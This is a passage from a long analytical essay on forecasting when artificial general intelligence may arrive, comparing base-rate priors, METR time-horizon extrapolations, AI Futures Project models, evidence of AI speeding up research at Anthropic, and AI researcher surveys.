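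| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | About ten exist, and fewer than 0.5 of them should succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two so far | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | About 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most informative and the conjectures the least, but described all four arguments as fairly weak. The first class is biased because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. His central estimate was 1/300, a cautious figure he chose partly to allow for this bias. He preferred a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and thought anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify.

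### The chance of AGI by the end of 2032

When *v* = 1, the yearly chances combine into a short formula. After *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

By the end of 2026 the field will have gone 70 years without achieving AGI, unless one accepts the claim that it already has. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the following six years is 6 ÷ (300 + 70 + 6 − 1) = 6/375, or 1.6%. This can be compared with Yarrow Bouchard's forecast of "significantly less than 0.1%", which covers a period ending at the same time.

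| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research, as judged in 1956 | Chance in the six years to the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 4.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 3.4% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 0.56% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.20% |
| 1/6,000 | 1.6% | 0.10% |

To reach 0.1% this way, a forecaster needs a first-trial probability of about 1 in 6,000. That forecaster would have had to believe in 1956 that AGI had a 50% chance of taking nearly 6,000 years or longer. Even the lowest first-trial probability that Davidson thought defensible gives 0.2%.

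The long record of failure only slightly strengthens the sceptic's case. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and no failed years, the estimate would be 6/305, or 2.0%. Seventy years of failure have lowered it by less than half a percentage point, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 5,700 years of failure in total.

Davidson tested starting the count in 5000 BC instead of 1956, since people have arguably been trying to automate their work since ancient times. He gave ancient years much less weight than modern ones, because there were fewer people and technology advanced far more slowly. Depending on whether he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 was worth between 139 and 220 modern years. Adding 220 failures lowers the 1.6% to 1.0%.

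### Counting research effort and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort, since the AI field was much larger in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. If the field grows at a steady percentage rate, each year contains the same number of these trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

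He took typical growth to be 4.3% a year, based on the number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014, and AI's growth to be about 11%, based on the number of published papers. At those rates, each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field, so the 70 failed years count as about 174 and the next six as about 15. The chance of AGI by the end of 2032 becomes 15 ÷ (300 + 174 + 15 − 1), or 3.1%, nearly double the calendar-year figure. Faster growth also increases the number of past failures, but the chance still rises because the 300 stays fixed. With these adjusted years, a sceptic would need a first-trial probability of about 1 in 15,000 to bring the chance down to 0.1%.

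Davidson's third kind of trial was a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop a single AI system. To use it, he had to estimate how much of an increase in computation was equivalent to a given increase in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years. The total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period, and a 44-fold reduction is about five and a half halvings, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He also had to guess future spending. The largest training run of 2020 had cost about $4.6 million, and he considered both $100 million and $100 billion for the largest one by 2036.

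In 2021, he estimated these chances of AGI by the end of 2036. The last column excludes most of the failures because it starts the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
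| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine them, he gave each kind of trial a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had expected AGI before 2020. This gave a central estimate of 8% by 2036, with 1% and 18% as the cautious and aggressive ends, and 20% by 2100. (Epoch AI's guide gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the calendar-year result for 2036.)

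Davidson also calculated that his central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Most people would say it had not, so 4.6% is the more relevant figure today.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation uses no information about what AI can do, so it gives 1.6% in a world with GPT-6 Astra and would give the same figure if the best system of 2026 could barely hold a conversation. Davidson deliberately excluded such evidence, along with estimates of research progress and the opinions of AI researchers, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He warned in 2021 that his near-term figures were too high, since the systems of that time were plainly not close to AGI. Whether this is still a reason to lower the estimate depends on the tests and trends that the calculation ignores. To get from 1.6% to 0.1%, a sceptic needs evidence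 that is about 16 times as likely if AGI is not coming by 2032 as if it is.

The method is also too coarse to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. If the definition also required skilled physical work, nobody could say whether the first-trial probability should fall from 1/300 to 1/400 or to 1/1,000.

Another assumption is that every year offers the same chance of success, although nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements. If we assume no knowledge of how many are still missing, and keep the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%, because probability shifts from the early years to later ones.

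The probability of AGI is much lower if one claims to know that several achievements are still missing. Davidson assumed that researchers had been attempting each of them since 1956, that each began with Laplace's generous 50%, and that they were independent, so progress on one gives no information about the others. With one achievement missing, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20%. With two it was 4%, with three 0.8%, and with five 0.03%. For the six years to the end of 2032, the chance is 6/77, or 7.8%, for a single missing achievement and about 0.05% for achieving all of them if three are missing.

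This is the easiest way to get below 0.1% within Davidson's framework, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the problems are independent. That assumption implies that if researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000 problems, they would have no more reason for optimism about the last three. In practice the same money, computing power and researchers contribute to all of the problems, and one new method might solve two at once. Long-term memory and data efficiency, for example, which a sceptic might list as two missing capabilities, are probably closely related.

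### Who bears the burden of proof?

A forecaster who finds no useful evidence is left with the starting probability, whereas in court the side with the burden of proof loses if it does not make its case. So someone who tells believers in near-term AGI that the burden is on them is in effect claiming that the starting probability is very low, and that claim also needs support.

Karnofsky thinks "that's too wild" is a reasonable first reaction to forecasts of transformative AI, and says it was his own. He examined several ways of supporting that reaction. People usually react this way because some simple comparison makes the claim look unlikely, as when a founder expects her startup to be the next Google.

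The comparison between this century and all others had troubled him most. He gives a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important in history, largely because of AI. But humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

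Karnofsky replies that there are reasons to single out this century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and the first programmable computers are less than a hundred years old. He suggests a 10% chance that people will found a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, which gives each century about 1 chance in 1,000 of being the decisive one. His own estimate is still more than a hundred times higher, and he accepts that he needs further evidence to justify it.

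A second comparison is with world economic growth, which has been a few per cent a year for two centuries. Automating research might raise it to 100% a year or more. Karnofsky answers that growth sped up over most of the economy's longer history, so a further acceleration would not be unprecedented. But he says the steady growth of recent times makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier, the near-term forecasts in dispute here.

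Karnofsky's forecast needs much less evidence if we start from Davidson's estimates. Karnofsky gives more than a 10% chance to AI that could automate research by 2036, and Davidson's starting figure for AGI, which would include such AI, was 8%. Evidence only 1.3 times as likely if Karnofsky is right as if he is wrong would raise 8% to 10%. Starting from the calendar-year figure of 4%, the evidence would have to be about 2.7 times as likely.

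The comparisons give starting probabilities from less than one in 10 million to 8%. They do not all concern the same event, and the most important century need not involve AI at all. But someone who insists on extraordinary evidence has usually chosen one of the lower probabilities, and should explain why it is a better guide than the record of ambitious research projects.

### Is 1% the least one can reasonably say?

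The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that nobody can be confident that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, is more than a decade away. He concludes that a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years.

An AI researcher replied in a comment that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the starting probability for any one of them is far below 1%. He thinks nothing has happened to raise it. He does not count progress in language models as progress toward superintelligence, because current models cannot work out which abilities they lack and then efficiently learn them. He added that most of the ideas behind these models are old, and that the only major innovation of the past decade was the transformer, the 2017 network design that language models use.

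Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that follows surprising progress in AI, when a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in one without such signs. He thinks it would be incredible for someone at the end of history to leave the present off a list of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of progress in computer science before superintelligence.

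The commenter drew a parallel with the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a programmable mechanical computer. Progress must have seemed very fast then, but the first general-purpose electronic computer was not finished until about a hundred years later. Chappell replied that Lovelace and Menabrea should have thought rapid progress more likely in their own time than in an average decade, while still being about 99% sure that it would soon meet an obstacle. This is a good answer, because one disappointing outcome does not show that a 1% forecast was too high.

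Uncertainty alone cannot justify the 1%. If it could, a hundred speculative technologies would each deserve at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, and we should expect one of them to arrive in every five-year period. Davidson used similar reasoning to set an upper limit on his first-trial probability. Chappell must therefore also rely on his evidence about the present decade, and the probability depends on how strong that evidence is.

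As a rough check, Davidson's formula gives a 1% probability of AGI within five years of the end of 2026 if the first-trial probability is about 1/430. His preferred range includes that value, but it also includes 1/1,000, which gives 0.47%. Superintelligence is also harder to achieve than AGI. Another participant, who broadly sided with Chappell, roughly estimated a 25% chance of AGI within a century, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, and divided by five to be cautious, which left 0.5% for the next decade. He thought that was still worth worrying about. A careful person could therefore end up somewhat below 1%, so the floor is better read as a rule of thumb than as a limit on what is reasonable.

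The commenter's figure is harder to defend because it depends on near-certainty that current methods are irrelevant. As with Bouchard's forecast, the total has to include the chance that he is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that he is wrong about current methods, and in that case he would give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within the decade, that possibility alone adds 1% to the total.

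### The objection that no reference class fits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in 2024. They argued that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy, and their argument applies to the arrival of AGI as well. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of thousands of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of unprecedented events in AI have neither similar cases nor a tested theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their probabilities as guesses expressed in numbers.

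Davidson's own work supports much of this. He calls his choices highly subjective, invites readers to enter their own numbers in an online tool, and says that people could reasonably differ from his estimates for each reference class by a factor of three or more. He proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left this for future research, so the method has no track record. One critic called the first-trial probability meaningless because AI research had no clear-cut first trial. This objection is easier to answer, because the first-trial probability expresses how long one would have expected the whole project to take, and one can estimate that without identifying a first attempt.

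Because no reference class is perfect, Davidson uses several and checks whether they give roughly similar probabilities. They agree to within about a factor of ten. That is too imprecise to distinguish 2% from 8%, but it does show that 0.1% is an unusual estimate that needs its own argument.

The objection also applies to sceptics. If nobody has a sound basis for saying 5%, nobody has one for saying 0.1% either, and refusing to give a number does not show that the probability is small. Governments and companies still have to decide whether to prepare, and if they do nothing, they are acting as if the probability were low enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case when they object to costly policies that depend on a particular figure. A policy that makes sense at 8% but not at 1% should not be based on Davidson's central estimate.

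People who have thought about AI catastrophe often put its probability at about 5%. A critic pointed out that the factors involved are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so he would expect some estimates of one in a thousand or one in a million, but hardly anyone gives them. He suspected that "5%" often just means "I can't rule it out". Someone who had settled near 5% explained that he partly deferred to knowledgeable people with much higher estimates, then lowered the result because he distrusted some of their reasoning. This is sensible, but the answer depends on how high the other estimates are, and he recognised that the method could reward people for exaggerating.

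Uncertainty about the right figure is a better reason for estimates of a few per cent. Someone who thinks 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right should use the average, 2.8%, nearly all of which comes from the 10%. Without the 10%, the average falls to 0.37%. Whether someone says 5% or 0.1% should therefore depend on whether they consider 10% or more a serious possibility, and they should be able to explain why they do or don't.

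## Extrapolation from measured trends

Forecasters who take seriously a 10% or higher chance of near-term transformative AI usually point to a trend. They pick something measurable that has been growing, estimate its growth rate, choose the level at which AI would count as transformative, and calculate when the trend would reach that level. Unlike Davidson's base rates, this method depends on what AI systems can do, so the forecast can change with every new model.

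### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind is in the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them.

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates instead.

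An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline. It can be written as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as *t* increases, and *H* is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which that probability is one half. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

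Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) listed the values up to Claude Opus 4.6 in *Import AI 455*. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | about 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | about 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
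| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours |

With the last entry, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it mostly fails. Once a model completes many of the longest tasks, that length is near or beyond the longest one tested, and a few odd results can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks would help, but timing a one-month task means paying several experts for a month each. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

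### From a growth rate to a date

The time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) already mentioned a possible doubling time of four months. If doubling continues at a fixed rate, then

months until the level is reached = months per doubling × log₂(level ÷ present horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. The table shows the same calculation for other levels, starting from 16 hours in May 2026.

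| Level chosen | Hours | Doublings needed | Four months per doubling | Seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working week | 40 | 1.3 | 5 months (October 2026) | 9 months (February 2027) |
| A working month | 167 | 3.4 | 14 months (July 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
| A working year | 2,000 | 7.0 | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| Ten working years | 20,000 | 10.3 | 41 months (October 2029) | 72 months (May 2032) |

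Requiring a horizon of one year instead of one month delays the date by 14 months at the faster growth rate and 25 months at the slower one. Using the slower rate instead of the faster one delays it by 10 months for the one-month horizon and 21 months for the one-year horizon. The two choices therefore matter about equally. The growth rate can be estimated from measurements of the horizon, but more measurements would not show how long a horizon AI needs to transform the economy.

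Clark notes that much of AI researchers' work consists of tasks that take a few hours, which favours setting the required time horizon low. But METR says that a horizon of eight hours, a normal working day, would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. METR's tasks are meant to be single pieces of work that can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, whereas a long debugging job in which each fix exposes a new problem counts as one long task. The required horizon is therefore the length of the longest indivisible task in the jobs that AI would have to take over, which nobody has measured.

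Requiring a longer time horizon for transformative AI delays its projected date surprisingly little. If horizons double every seven months, the required horizon would have to be more than a thousand working years to put the date ten years away. If they double every four months, it would have to be more than eight million working years. Someone who thinks transformative AI is more than ten years away must instead argue that the trend will slow, or that no horizon on tasks like METR's would be enough.

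The past trend is only weak evidence against a slowdown. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity on a particular date. METR did not fit a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Small differences in the data would therefore greatly change the estimated ceiling. The measurements so far would look much the same whether the ceiling was 50 hours or 50,000.

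### From a date to a probability

A single date doesn't show this uncertainty, so forecasters assign probabilities to the inputs. Suppose a forecaster considers the two doubling times equally likely, and the monthly and yearly levels equally likely too. Three of the four combinations reach their level by the end of 2028, which gives a 75% chance by then. A 40% chance that the trend breaks down or measures the wrong thing would lower this to 45%. All four combinations reach their level well within ten years, so to arrive at a ten-year probability of 1%, the forecaster would have to be 99% sure that the trend will break down or that it measures the wrong thing.

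The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does something similar with a more detailed model. It runs many simulations with different inputs and counts how many reach a milestone by each date. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the formula above, lowering the required horizon brings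 the date forward by about six months on its own. That change may have been sensible, but it was a judgement about the horizon needed and didn't follow from any measurement of the horizon.

The group later acknowledged this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), writing that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two methods. One projects the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

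In the simple version of the uplift method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives around May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows precisely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study whose results METR thought were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With that value, the same calculation gives 44 months. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in a survey, which gives 13 months. An earlier survey found 1.25, but the two figures are hard to compare because the earlier one is the median answer of heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool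 and the later one is a geometric mean.

A reader of the forecast raised the deeper objection that a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work alone, because a tool produces nothing if nobody uses it, however much it multiplies a programmer's output. In the full model, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI will eventually handle every programming task, because it considers a permanent human advantage in some of them unrealistic. This assumption is plausible, but it largely rules out a sceptic's main claim from the start.

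The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is only modest evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for all three. They said they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for it. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. All the group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so accounting for a possible deliberate pause or new law would lower the probabilities further.

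### The critique of the earlier model

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. The blogger titotal (2025) criticized the model behind its dates at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of the critique concerned the assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. *The practical value of flawed models*, a friendly response to titotal, also calls the superexponential curve unjustified. Its author had set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero when experimenting with the simulation.

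A small change in the shape of the curve has a large effect. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the seven doublings to a working year take 21 months instead of 28. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, reaching a working year takes 38 months and the horizon never becomes infinite.

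Lifland replied that superexponential growth was plausible, and he had given it a 45% probability in the original model. One reason to expect it is that people can keep a project going almost indefinitely, so an AI that fully matched them might have an infinite time horizon. He released an updated model that dealt with some objections, though titotal thought most still applied. Lifland also defended the model as the "least bad" one available and said publishing it let others criticise and improve it.

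titotal's standard was that a model should have a strong conceptual justification, or a good record against existing data, before anyone bases decisions on it. Few forecasts of new technology meet that standard. But being the least bad model doesn't make a model precise, and a forecaster who accepts both points should use it with a much wider range of dates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project itself listed the strong disagreement about superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

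### Unreliable success and tidy tasks

A worker who fails half the time is of little use in most jobs, and trying again doesn't always help. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. Measuring those would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The logistic curve gives a rough estimate of the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons. If a model's 80% horizon were a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than five minutes.

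METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as horizons at lower reliability. If so, requiring high reliability only delays the date. Closing a 200-fold gap takes nearly eight doublings, which is about 31 months at the faster rate and 54 at the slower one. Adding 54 months to the date when horizons reach a working year at the slower rate gives the end of 2034. That is later than most believers in near-term AGI expect, but still within ten years.

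METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions, and a computer can usually score the result. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee, who lacks an experienced colleague's background knowledge, could do in two hours. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores fell substantially when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

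The difference may not be temporary. Toby Ord argues that recent progress has been concentrated in mathematics and programming because a model can practise there millions of times and check its answers. An AI could not learn to run a profitable café by first running 100,000 unprofitable ones. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, including self-driving and computer use, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A job whose horizon is 100 times shorter lags by 6.6 doublings, or 27 to 47 months. The lag would be much longer if the trend in that job were slower, as Ord's argument gives some reason to expect.

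### Evidence from real research work

OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI provide the most direct evidence that the trend overstates AI's usefulness. In his November 2026 post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares these data with benchmark horizons and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario suggest. The horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

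The second finding, that the gap is widening, matters more. If AI were always ten times worse at real research than at benchmarks, but improved equally fast at both, automated research would be delayed by only 3.3 doublings, or one to two years. A widening gap means that AI is improving more slowly at real research than at benchmarks, so the benchmark growth rate is the wrong one to extrapolate. Naam's evidence for this covers only a few months and includes little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. Still, forecasts of when AI will automate research should give considerable weight to records of real research, which support a slower trend than METR's tasks do.

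Growth could also slow on the benchmarks themselves. According to Ord, part of the past growth in computing power came from companies spending more and moving existing chip capacity into AI, and neither can go on indefinitely. New factories take years to build, so each further tenfold increase may take longer than the last. The supply of human writing to train on is also limited. The AI Futures Project partly allows for this. It told a reader that its forecast assumes slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers further into the future, which stretches the distribution towards later dates.

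### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI could offset slower growth in computing power if it did more of the research. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. It concluded that by October the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

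If METR is right, and if time horizons speed up as much as Anthropic's other scores, the doubling time would fall from four months to two. Models would then reach a time horizon of one working year 14 months after May 2026, instead of 28. That would take 21 months if the trend sped up by a factor of 1.3, and nine months if it sped up by a factor of 3.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts within days, and all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top human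 experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The measurement behind this is less certain than the size of these changes suggests. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers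 tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

The strongest data are also private. TheZvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out a reading that the released models alone would allow, in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump with no lasting change in the growth rate. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details would help others go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public,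 and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating.

Some of the evidence suggests that research still depends on people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely contributes fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. If half of a research project is programming and AI makes that half 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.9 times faster.

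The remaining half includes choosing experiments and noticing which problems are important, and Ord doubts that current systems have shown these abilities. Halstead mentions preliminary results from another group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas on tasks with checkable answers. Nobody knows yet whether this carries over to questions whose answers can't be checked.

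### Does a speed-up keep growing?

In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI would help it make a larger one. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simplified model, if each improvement leads to another a fifth as large, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, which never exceeds 1.25, whereas the total has no limit if each improvement is at least as large as the last. Naam added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

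Noah Smith summarises the dispute in the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Naam had relied partly on the lack of any sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR's assessment has weakened that argument more than his other one, that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also suggest that research is getting harder, based on spending data that show each unit of AI progress costing more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem within about three years. He expects AI systems that work tirelessly on research to make many easy discoveries that people have missed.

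In Infobae, METR said it saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but had no confidence in that conclusion, so its view does little to settle who is right. This dispute matters less for a ten-year forecast than for one about 2027. Even without acceleration, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would reach one working year in 2030 and ten working years in 2032.

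## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and market prices

Few people can judge for themselves whether AI research will speed itself up. Most have to rely on what experts conclude, or on what investors seem to expect, judging by their trades.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals. For the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses who had published in one of six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

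The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should consider only feasibility, not adoption. They should also ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, half of the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average of the 1,714 curves reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

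The average can differ a lot from what a typical researcher believes. If a fifth of the respondents had given a 50% chance by 2027 and everyone else had given zero, the average for 2027 would still have been 10%.

AI Impacts also asks when "full automation of labour" will be possible, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But in the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the date for occupations was about 75 years later, and every survey since has shown a large gap.

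| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. One possibility is that the two words make people imagine different things. "Task" suggests something short and well specified, like translating a page, while "occupation" suggests everything a surgeon does over a career. In that case the researchers were forecasting two different events, and the earlier date describes something closer to benchmark performance than to replacing workers. Another possibility is that many of them had no settled forecast and gave a number that felt right for the question's wording. The surveys can't separate these explanations, but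 under either one it is misleading to quote 2047 or 2042 alone. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) calls its own headline date biased because it leaves out the answers about occupations.

Even specialists mix up the wordings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the 69-year gap as one between full automation and machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The gap is actually between full automation and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a much harder standard, so the review's wording makes the gap look less strange than it is.

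Neither wording of the survey question supports a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an average forecast of a 10% chance that every occupation will be automatable by 2037, fourteen years after the survey. Most of that 10% may come from a minority who gave early dates, but a minority of a few hundred published researchers still deserves some weight.

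### Who answered, and when

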